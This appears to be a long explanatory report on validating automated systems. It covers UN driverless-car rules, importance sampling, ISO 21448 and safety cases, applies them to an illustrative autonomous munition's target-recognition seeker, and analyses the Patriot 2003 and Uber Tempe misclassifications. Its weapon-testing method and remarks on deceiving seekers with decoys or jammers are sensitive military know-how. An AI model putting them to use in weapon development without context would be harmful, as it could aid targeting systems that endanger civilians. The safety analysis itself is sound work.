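The United Nations rules on automated driving now include the combination of simulation, track and road testing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that follows vehicle regulations, calls it "multi-pillar validation". Manufacturers must also run a safety management system, document a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use) and monitor their cars after deployment.

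UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists further requirements. The safety management system must be audited and must cover the whole life of the driving system. Simulators and other test environments must meet credibility criteria. Each car must record safety-relevant data and drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, in two votes on identical texts. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, the parties who took part from a 1958 agreement, under which countries accept each other's approvals, voted unanimously in favour. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to that agreement. They were among 13 countries that added the rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual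 recognition.

The regulation under the 1958 agreement, which will be Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do. It will probably take effect at the end of January 2027, although UN News had expected this within about a month of the vote.

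The rules largely leave it to judgement whether the evidence is sufficient. When the forum considered the drafts in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the working group explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. In September, delegates were still discussing a guidance document, whose May draft also covers the credibility of simulations. A defence ministry could adopt the three kinds of test and the requirement to check the simulator, but the rules do not set a number of encounters for it to copy.

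### Making rare events common

A tester who picks dangerous scenarios sees more failures than a driver would, so the raw count says nothing about the failure rate in use. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester runs rare conditions far more often than they occur, then gives each result a weight:

weight = how often the condition occurs in use / how often it occurs in the test

Suppose a condition occurs once in 10,000 encounters, and the system fails 20% of the time when the condition is present. The condition then causes 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002 failures per encounter, or one in 50,000. In 1,000 encounters drawn from ordinary use, a tester would have less than a 10% chance of meeting the condition at all, and a 2% chance of seeing it cause a failure.

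Now the tester creates the condition in half of the 1,000 runs. The system fails in 20% of those 500 runs, which makes 100 failures. Each has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Suppose that the system makes no errors in the other 500 runs. The estimated failure rate is

100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002

which is correct. The estimate is also fairly precise. With 500 runs, chance moves the measured 20% by about 3.5 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, so the estimate lies between about 0.0000165 and 0.0000235. Ordinary sampling would need some 6 million encounters to do as well.

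Danger in real traffic is harder to reproduce in a test, because it usually arises from a sequence of actions by several drivers rather than from one condition that a tester can switch on. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to create such sequences. They first built a simulation in which the surrounding cars behave as in recorded traffic. The network then selected when one of those cars would do something dangerous, such as cutting in, while the others drove normally. They weighted each simulated drive by P(x)/q(x), where P(x) is the probability of that sequence of manoeuvres in recorded traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test.

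Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Crashes are so rare that the ordinary version of this method learned nothing. They therefore removed the uninformative moments from the training data (99.3% of all time steps in one experiment) and joined up the rest. For the final test environment, they rewarded the network for making the weighted estimate more precise, not for causing as many crashes as possible. A variant that learned from drives generated by its own changing policy produced a test that underestimated the crash rate.

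A simulated car on a two-lane motorway crashed about once in 312 drives of 400 metres in the trained environment, and about once in 6.3 million such drives in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. The table gives the number of drives needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained environment | Reduction |
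|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two tracks, a real Lincoln drove among vehicles that existed only in a simulator.

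Feng and colleagues call the method unbiased, meaning that it gives the same answer on average as their simulation of ordinary traffic. If that simulation is wrong about how often people cut in, the estimate is wrong too. They varied only the moving objects and the shape of the road, two of the six layers, and mention weather as a possible extension. The network chose only manoeuvres, so the experiment measured how well the car reacts to other cars. A comparable test of target recognition would have to vary what objects look like, including their paint schemes and shadows.

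Later work uses such methods mainly to look for failures. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes dense reinforcement learning as a way to expose them. It also notes that reinforcement learning in driving often suffers from unsafe exploration and infrequent rewards, and it uses risk fields, which map the danger around the car, to guide the learning more continuously. A search for failures needs no weights, so it is easier to transfer to weapons than the estimate of a failure rate.

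### A scenario for a weapon

The three levels also work for a weapon, but with different parameters. A functional scenario might be an ambulance standing partly hidden behind a hedge in a village, in the rain, with other civilian vehicles nearby. The next table gives illustrative ranges for the parameters and one concrete test. Its last column lists the best source for estimating how often each value will occur in a future war.

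| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario | Source for the frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Tank, army truck, civilian truck, tractor, bus, ambulance | Ambulance | Intelligence on enemy forces, civilian vehicle registers |
| Range | 500 to 4,000 m | 1,500 m | The weapon's planned flight paths |
| Aspect (which side faces the sensor) | 0 to 360° | 135° | Partly the flight paths, partly unknown |
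| Occlusion (share of the object hidden) | 0 to 70% | 40% | Unknown, since the enemy chooses how to hide |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow | Rain | Weather records |
| Civilian vehicles within 50 m | 0 to 10 | 3 | Peacetime traffic counts, until people flee |

The system is expected not to label the ambulance as a target. The tester should then replace the ambulance with a tank, leaving everything else unchanged, to check whether the system misses targets at the same threshold.

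With six objects, five ranges, twelve aspects, and four values for each of the other three parameters, the grid has 23,040 concrete scenarios. Running them all at ten live encounters a day would take more than six years. Testers can reduce the number of runs by covering every pair of parameter values instead of every combination of all six. Pairing every aspect with every object takes at least 72 runs, and a well-chosen set of nearly the same size can cover most or all of the other pairs. But such a set could miss an error that occurs only when three or more conditions combine, such as an ambulance seen from behind, in fog, with its lower half hidden.

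Simulation can fill in the rest of the grid if the tester checks it, as Groh and colleagues propose, by comparing a live trial with a simulated run of the same scene. This is harder for a weapon than for the cut-in, because a simulator that tests braking mainly has to get positions and speeds right, while one that tests recognition has to reproduce what the sensor would record, including wet paint, leaves in front of the bonnet and radar echoes from the house behind. Fifty live trials could directly check only 0.2% of the 23,040 scenes, so the tester has to judge how far the agreement found in those scenes extends to others.

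A simulator can still be useful before anyone has settled that question. Software could search the grid for scenes in which the classifier labels an ambulance as a tank, much as Feng and colleagues' network searched for crashes, and the tester could then stage the worst of them on a range. These trials would not give a false-target rate, but if the error also occurs on the range, the developer has found a real weakness in a few live trials. If it doesn't, the simulator may be at fault.

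### No recorded traffic from the next war

To estimate an overall failure rate from scenario tests, the tester needs to know how often each scenario occurs. Car makers get these frequencies from recorded traffic, which remains useful because next year's motorway traffic will largely resemble last year's. An army can record encounters in one war, but their frequencies may not hold in the next, which could be fought in a different climate, among different vehicles and against an enemy who hides differently.

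Suppose the example with 1,000 runs was a weapon test, and the rare condition was a civilian truck covered with branches. The testers estimated that it would occur once in 10,000 encounters with protected objects. In the war, civilians begin to hide their trucks from drones, and the condition occurs once in 200. Each failure should have had a weight of 0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01, and the correct estimate is

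100 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.001

The true rate is 50 times the estimate, even though the software and the test results have not changed. The army would expect ten false targets of this kind in 10,000 encounters, whereas the test report had led it to expect one in 50,000.

The confidence interval, 0.0000165 to 0.0000235, accounts only for chance variation in the 500 runs, not for a mistake about how often trucks carry branches. If that frequency is wrong, more runs would only narrow the interval around the same wrong value. The ordinary test without reweighting has a similar weakness, as the example with villages and open country showed, but importance sampling makes it easy to overlook, because a result such as 0.00002 looks like a measurement even though it depends partly on a forecast of conditions in the war.

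As with the villages, it helps to report the failure rate in each condition separately from how often the condition occurs. The 20% failure rate for trucks under branches was measured, and it remains valid as long as the trucks and branches in the war resemble those in the test. A commander can combine it with several possible frequencies. If the condition occurs one time in 10,000, it adds 0.00002 to the false-target rate; at one in 200 it adds 0.001, and at one in 20 it adds 0.01. If the last figure is unacceptable, the commander can forbid the weapon's use where such trucks are common. Some frequencies can be estimated better than others. Decades of weather records give a reasonable estimate for fog in a particular region in November. Estimates for occlusion deserve the least trust, because an enemy who learns of a weakness can deliberately make the rare condition common.

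### Scenarios that nobody listed

A maker whose system passes all 23,040 scenes can claim complete coverage only of its own grid, which does not include, for example, an ambulance with a ladder and a rolled-up carpet on its roof. In 2018, Menzel and colleagues made a related criticism of the systematic methods for choosing test values, which they said lacked a way to determine what coverage would be meaningful.

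Part of the loss happens when engineers turn words into parameters. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) observes that an operational design domain is larger when described in words than by parameters, and calls the mismatch a major source of insufficient specifications. A parameter for snow depth from 0 to 20 centimetres leaves out the burst pipes, collapsed roofs and cars buried to the windows that "villages in winter" includes.

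PEGASUS looked for such weaknesses in its own method. According to Speh and colleagues, ISO 26262, the standard for electronic failures in cars, requires a sufficiently complete description of the system before the safety work begins, which conflicts with an open world whose features nobody can count. They recommended using a scenario database to find gaps in knowledge, but wrote that gaps may remain even after a system is compared with the database. They also warned against applying evidence beyond the assumptions under which testers obtained it. Even some of the project's partners thought the safety argument was meant to show that the tested system was safe, when it only gave reasons to think the test method was suitable.

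Importance sampling cannot correct for a scenario that nobody listed. The estimate is unbiased only if every situation that can occur and cause a failure has some chance of appearing in the test. An unlisted scenario has no chance of appearing, so the tester has no result to weight.

The example with 1,000 runs shows how large the remaining uncertainty can be. The tester ran 500 encounters without the rare condition and saw no failure. Even if those were a fair sample of everything else that happens in use, they would only put an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate there, which is 300 times the estimate of 0.00002 for the known condition. Lowering the bound to 0.00002 would take about 150,000 encounters without a failure, all from actual use or something very close to it. The problem that RAND described therefore remains for scenarios that nobody has thought of, and finding those is a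 central task of the standard ISO 21448.

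## ISO 21448: safety when nothing has broken

Before ISO 21448, car makers had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, which covers faults such as a broken wire or a programming mistake that makes software depart from its specification. It is based on the assumption that a car is safe if it works exactly as specified. That is reasonable for an airbag, which engineers have long known how to test, but not for a system that has to interpret a scene.

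ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on a motorway. An engineer looking for faults might find none. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) points out that radars also pick up "ghosts" and that direct sunlight blinds cameras. Errors of this kind contributed to deaths when Patriot missiles hit friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 and when an Uber test car hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

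According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), engineers saw the need for a second standard while revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018. ISO first published a specification, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), mainly for emergency brakes and for assistance systems that leave a human driver in charge. The full standard, published in June 2022, covers every level of automation and adds a chapter on monitoring cars in use. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) explains that UN rules for automated lane keeping require assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, and that a German regulation accepts compliance with the standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

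The 2022 edition is still current, but a second edition is in preparation. Work on it began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. The Serbian standards institute's entry for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* lists 3 July 2026 as the start of the study of a working draft. It shows no amendment since 2022 and gives the draft the same scope as the current edition.

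### How a working seeker attacks a tractor

Suppose a small munition circles over farmland and searches for self-propelled guns with an infrared camera in its nose, the seeker. Its software may take a tractor with a long implement, such as the arm of a hedge cutter, for a gun carrier, because both have a warm engine and something long and thin sticking out. (All figures for the seeker are illustrative.)

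A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance, and the seeker has both kinds. Its specification is incomplete because its engineers described the target as a warm vehicle with a long projection and trained the software without pictures of farm machinery. The seeker's performance is limited by its camera, which spreads 640 pixels across a 10-degree view. At 2,000 metres, each pixel covers about 55 centimetres, which is wider than a gun barrel or the arm of a hedge cutter.

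These weaknesses do no harm until a triggering condition occurs, here a tractor seen from the side with its arm stretched forward. The classifier then gives the wrong label, which ISO calls an output insufficiency because it occurs in one element of the system. If the munition dives at the tractor, that is hazardous behaviour of the whole system. Whether anyone is hurt depends on other circumstances, such as whether the farmer is in the cab or an operator calls off the attack in time.

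Putze and colleagues found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although it uses the term to define "hazard", "triggering condition" and "functional insufficiency". They propose to define it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and to define a hazard separately as a potential source of harm. Without a definition, testers might disagree about whether to record an error when the seeker labels a tractor as a gun at 2,000 metres and corrects itself at 1,200. For the rates in this example, every encounter in which the seeker would act on a wrong label counts as a false target, even if an operator would have stopped the attack.

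### Four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. This gives four areas, and the developers have to make the two hazardous ones small enough.

| Area | Example for the seeker | What changes its size |
|---|---|---|
| Known and hazardous | Tractor with a long implement | Engineers change the seeker or restrict its use, and tests show that the error has become rare enough |
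| Unknown and hazardous | Grain auger, a long tube on wheels that nobody has thought of | Analysis, simulation and flights over ordinary farmland bring such scenarios to light |
| Known and not hazardous | Bus that the seeker ignored in repeated tests | Grows as engineers solve known problems and test further scenes |
| Unknown and not hazardous | Combine harvester at night, which the seeker would ignore although nobody has tested it | Shrinks as testers examine more scenes and find them harmless |

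*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that identifying a hazard moves it from unknown to known, and mitigating it moves it into the known area that is not hazardous. Discovering the grain auger therefore adds to the list of known hazards but does not make the seeker more dangerous.

Testers cannot measure the unknown hazardous area by counting the hazardous scenarios they have found. If they have found twelve, they may have missed one more or a hundred. But they can use error-free encounters in realistic conditions to put an upper bound on how often all the remaining weaknesses together cause errors, as in RAND's calculation.

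### The method from specification to service

The work starts with a description of what the system should do, where it should do it and its known limits. The seeker should attack self-propelled guns on tracks or wheels, over open farmland, by day or night but not in fog. It may act on a label at any distance up to 2,000 metres.

Engineers then identify the hazards and decide how much risk they will accept. ISO defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For cars, engineers also consider whether the people involved can avoid the harm. A driver may be able to override a car that brakes for no reason, but a farmer can do almost nothing about an approaching munition. Only an operator with a clear picture and enough time could prevent the harm.

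The acceptance criterion defines what level of risk is reasonable. ISO suggests that car makers might base it on traffic statistics and express it as one accident per a given number of kilometres. Suppose the army buying the seeker will accept at most one attack on a protected vehicle in 100 flights. If a typical flight passes 20 such vehicles, the false-target rate must not exceed one in 2,000 encounters, or 0.05%.

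Next the engineers look for functional insufficiencies and for the conditions that would trigger them. They go through the sensors, the algorithms and the ways in which people might misuse the system. Someone thinks of the tractor. Farm records suggest that one in 200 protected vehicles in the area will carry a long implement, and in simulation the seeker mislabels 30% of these. The expected contribution to the false-target rate is

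0.005 × 0.3 = 0.0015

or 0.15%, three times the limit for all errors together.

The seeker therefore has to change. The contents list of ISO 21448 names several kinds of measure, and the engineers can use all of them:

- They modify the system by adding farm machinery to the training images.
- They restrict its function so that it acts on a label only within 500 metres, where a pixel covers 14 centimetres and a barrel is about two pixels wide.
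- They hand over authority by asking an operator to confirm each target.
- They address foreseeable misuse, such as an operator who approves every label without looking.

That operator is like the driver in ISO's example who falls asleep while an assistance system steers the car. In both cases the misuse keeps the person from stopping the harm, though it does not cause the machine's error.

Each measure has a drawback. At 500 metres the camera covers a strip 87 metres wide, compared with 350 metres at the original distance, so the munition can check only a quarter as much ground on each pass and will miss more guns. Adding a radar might help, because the seeker would then attack the wrong object only if camera and radar both erred. But the engineers cannot multiply the two error rates to find how often that would happen, since a long steel arm may look like a barrel to both sensors.

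After these changes, the engineers return to the specification and repeat the analysis. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes the same loop for learned software, in which engineers modify the function if the risk is too high, then test it to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

For that argument they need validation targets, the test results that would show that the system meets the acceptance criterion. Suppose they allot 0.01% of the permitted 0.05% to tractors with long implements and 0.04% to everything else. Since these tractors make up one in 200 encounters, the seeker may mislabel at most 2% of them. By RAND's formula, 149 encounters with such tractors without an error would support that bound at 95% confidence. For everything else, the target is 7,488 encounters without an error. (If each bound has 95% confidence, the confidence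 that both hold may be as low as 90%.)

The 149 encounters are part of the evaluation of known scenarios. Testers vary the tractor, the implement, the viewing angle and the weather, because 149 pictures of one machine would count as far fewer trials. They also check separately whether the camera delivers the promised resolution, whether the software reads the image correctly, and whether the munition turns away in time after an operator's command.

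To test unknown scenarios, the testers need encounters that nobody has selected. They could mount the seeker, without a warhead, on an aircraft and fly it over working farms. If it records 100 different vehicles a day, it will reach 7,488 vehicles in 75 days. If it labels a grain auger as a gun on day 40, the engineers now know about that hazard, but they have missed the validation target. They must go back to the modification step, and after retraining they can't simply add the first 40 days to the new version's record.

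If the tests succeed, the developers assess all the evidence together and recommend whether to release the system. ISO's method then continues with monitoring of the system in use. Car makers can collect data from their cars after a near miss, but a munition destroys the evidence along with itself. The army would have to keep the last images the munition sent by radio and send someone to identify what it hit, possibly behind enemy lines. It would also need the authority to suspend the weapon's use if farmers began to drive a new kind of machine that the weapon might mistake for a target.

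### A case that others can check

A safety case combines these pieces into one argument. US defence documents call it an assurance case. The University of York publishes a method for writing one, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026). Version 1.1, issued in July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage.

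The main claim in a SACE argument is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. SACE divides this claim into safety inside and outside the conditions the system is meant for. Inside them, the developers must show that they have found the hazardous scenarios and reduced the risk enough. They define a safe way of operating, derive requirements from it, and produce evidence that the design meets those requirements.

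For the seeker, the claim "tractors with long implements cause no more than 0.01% false targets" would rest on the test with 149 tractors and the estimate that such tractors make up one in 200 encounters. The test provides no evidence for the estimate, so a reviewer should ask for the farm records too. SACE marks such points in the argument and requires a separate justification for confidence in them. The list of hazards also needs such a justification, because even a perfect answer to every hazard on the list gives little assurance if the list is badly incomplete.

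UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, also requires a safety case. It gives developers a long list of topics to address but lets them choose the methods and the acceptable level of risk. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, has drawn up objectives for autonomous systems in any field. One is that the system should tolerate inputs inconsistent with its training data. The seeker would meet this objective by giving no label to a machine unlike any in its training data, if it could detect that the machine was unfamiliar.

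A safety case can also be written to persuade. Hawkins and colleagues use a common definition that requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but an argument can be compelling without being valid. The people who write a safety case usually work for the developer and know from the start what conclusion they need. They could truthfully report 7,488 encounters without a false target and leave out that the flights took place in winter, when the grain augers were in barns.

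This happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft, which had a safety case when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

The objection is a good reason to distrust a polished document, but a developer without a safety case can leave out the winter flights just as easily. With a written argument, a critic at least knows which claim to challenge. It helps if the developers set the validation targets before the test, and if independent reviewers can run their own trials. For example, a reviewer of the seeker could insist on flights during the harvest. Such a review is harder for weapons, because few outsiders are allowed to see the evidence.

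### Risk to whom?

A limited search found no published application of ISO 21448 to a weapon. The closest work is *Managing Inherent Risk*, in which Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) compare civilian and military ideas of risk, including the standard's definition of safety. They use an air-defence missile as an example but do not apply the standard's steps to it. They conclude that civilian approaches to safety apply only partly to defence.

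Related research on weapons starts from frameworks other than ISO 21448. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2025), in *Operating itself safely*, start from the Royal Navy's safety case, which combines a certificate that equipment is "safe to operate" with a declaration that trained people "operate safely". They propose merging the two for autonomous weapons containing AI, because such a weapon takes over part of the operator's role. Maathuis and Cools, in *Risks and Control Measures*, see a notable gap in research on the safety of these weapons.

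The most obvious obstacle to using ISO 21448 is that a weapon is meant to cause harm. ISO's concept of misuse excludes use of a system "with the intention to cause harm". If engineers treated the destruction of an enemy gun as a risk to reduce, making the seeker miss would count as a safety improvement.

Braun and colleagues avoid this by separating three kinds of risk: unintended harm from the system, intended harm to an attacker, and harm from the attacker the system is meant to stop. They would leave intended harm to military decisions and the law of armed conflict, and reduce unintended harm much as civilian engineers do. A false target counts as unintended harm. For target recognition, "unreasonable risk" would then mean unreasonable risk to people and objects that the weapon is not allowed to attack, including its own side's troops.

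The definition of harm also needs to be wider. ISO 21448 uses the definition in ISO 26262, which, as Putze and colleagues note, covers injury to people but not damage to property. By that definition, a seeker that destroyed an empty school would have caused no harm. The law of armed conflict protects civilian objects too, so a weapon's developers have to count damage to them as harm even when nobody is inside.

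A harder question is whether a military benefit may offset the risk to civilians. Braun and colleagues propose balancing all three kinds of risk, because without an outside threat there would be little reason to accept the dangers of a missile battery. This is plausible in their example, since the missiles defend the same city that their falling debris threatens. With the seeker, the benefit goes to the soldiers whom the gun would have shelled, while the risk falls on farmers who may live on the other side of the front. The total could be favourable even if the false-target rate were too high to justify to the farmers. It is better to set a separate limit on the risk to protected people and objects, and to consider military benefit only for weapons that stay within it.

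### Who sets the limit

No public body is known to have set an accepted false-target rate for a weapon. ISO 21448 doesn't set a general acceptable accident rate for cars either. It defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", and leaves developers to turn that into a criterion. Hawkins and colleagues also assume that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe".

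Car makers can at least start from accident statistics when they choose how much risk to accept, and regulators or courts can challenge their choice. For weapons, Braun and colleagues explain, the US military standard for system safety leaves acceptance of the remaining risk to the procuring authority. They also point out that people may tolerate far more risk in wartime than in peacetime, and that a weapon can take decades to develop.

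The seeker's limit of one attack on a protected vehicle in 100 flights was arbitrary. An army that chose one in 1,000 would need about ten times as many error-free encounters, and nothing in ISO 21448 would settle which limit was right. But the method requires the army to write down its limit, and a lawyer or member of parliament with access to the file can then question it.

### Deliberate interference

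The standard's scope excludes cybersecurity threats, which the car industry covers in a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. It also excludes "feature abuse", deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. ISO's 2021 draft of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* gives the example of a driver using a substitute hand to fool a sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a learned pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, therefore does not discuss attacks.

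An enemy can deceive the seeker without touching its software. Soldiers could hang farm equipment on a gun so that the seeker ignores the gun, or leave poles on tractors to draw the weapon to false targets. The scope of ISO 21448 does not mention people who deliberately alter the scene to mislead the sensors, which is neither a cyberattack in the usual sense nor abuse by the weapon's user. Developers who followed the standard could therefore leave such people out of their analysis.

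The method in ISO 21448 could include deception. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) uses the standard's improvement process to work out which parts of a system fail, and which remain safe, when somebody attacks its sensors. Engineers could treat a pole on a tractor as a triggering condition and test how the seeker responds. But they cannot use farm records to estimate how often the seeker will meet one, because the enemy decides how many tractors carry poles.

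### Restricting place, time and target

Restricting the domain of use carries over to weapons more easily. The estimate that one in 200 protected vehicles is a tractor with a long implement may hold for most of the year, but in the busiest farming weeks the figure could rise to one in 20. Even if the seeker mislabels only 2% of them, they would then add

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

or 0.1%, to the false-target rate, twice the limit for all errors. The army could forbid the weapon's use over farmland in those weeks. It could also keep the weapon away from villages, or remove wheeled guns from the target list if they are the ones that most resemble tractors.

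Someone or something has to enforce such limits. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that an automated vehicle must by default keep itself within its operational design domain, so the ability to do this is part of safety. SACE likewise calls for evidence from developers that a system recognises the boundary and remains sufficiently safe beyond it. A car that enters fog can slow down and stop, but a munition in flight cannot, so its developers have to choose another safe response, such as having it fly to an empty area and come down without arming its warhead.

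A seeker can enforce time limits with just a clock, but it needs a reliable position to enforce limits on place. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, the seeker may be unable to determine whether it is over a field or a village. The cautious rule is that a seeker without a reliable position should count as outside its domain and attack nothing. But an enemy could then protect every gun in the area with a jammer, so the army will be under pressure to relax the rule.

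## Two misclassifications: Patriot in Iraq in 2003 and Uber in Tempe in 2018

Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. ISO 21448 did not yet exist, but its central idea, that a system can cause harm without malfunctioning, applies to both cases. The Uber car reported no fault in any sensor or computer, and the Patriot system that destroyed a British Tornado followed the criteria in its software. Investigators described the Tornado and Uber accidents in enough detail for readers to consider which tests would have revealed the weaknesses beforehand.

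### Tempe: 5.6 seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, where there was no crossing. A Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system approached at 44 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

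| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
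| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm, start of a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel |

The car tracked Herzberg until the crash. Judging by the lane widths, she walked about 30 feet across the road in those 5.6 seconds, so her direction should have been clear. But the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, so each time it relabeled Herzberg, it treated her as a new object that had not yet moved.

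The software also used an object's label to predict its movement. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Uber's engineers had not designed it to allow for pedestrians intending to cross the road away from a crossing. It could still have predicted her path across the road from her speed if it had consistently labelled her as a pedestrian, but it never gave her that label.

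When the software recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to prevent phantom braking. The engineers had also limited braking to 7 m/s². If braking that hard could not prevent a crash, the car would only slow down gently and sound an alarm.

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, having detected the emergency when it was about 22 metres from her. A rough estimate from the recorded speeds is that if it had braked at 7 m/s² from that point, it would have hit her at about 17 mph. But a further limit on how quickly braking could build up meant that the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and it had only 1.2 seconds before impact. Without the delay but with this limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

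The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and her final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

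Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off during automated driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its standard system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

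### A Tornado and a Hornet

Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In Iraq its task was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions.

The battery sends a radio "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply.

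In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw the symbol of an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They received no IFF reply and had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the aircraft.

The British inquiry found IFF problems on both sides, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Its encrypted mode worked when ground staff checked it before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the flight. The battery's encrypted IFF worked, but the crew had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The crew's communications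 equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery.

The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. It added that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

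American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence by the crew, who had followed their rules of engagement. FlightGlobal says the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The British inquiry considered them fully trained, but found that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms or the specific threats from Iraq.

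On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet that was returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board indicates that the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that investigators attributed the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers had also violated launch procedures, but that the published findings did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the jet. The Board's public summary does not state whether the Hornet's transponder worked or how long the crews had to decide. The Tornado case is therefore a firmer basis for comparison with Tempe.

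### Insufficiencies and triggers

The next table describes both accidents in the terms of ISO 21448. The investigators did not use these terms, so the classification is an inference.

| | Uber and Herzberg | Patriot and the Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Vehicle, unknown object, bicycle | Anti-radiation missile |
| Insufficiency in the specification | No provision for people who cross away from a crossing; loss of earlier positions with each new label | Missile criteria too broad for the threat in Iraq |
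| Insufficiency in performance | Failure to recognise a person pushing a bicycle | Failure to distinguish a descending aircraft from a missile without an IFF reply |
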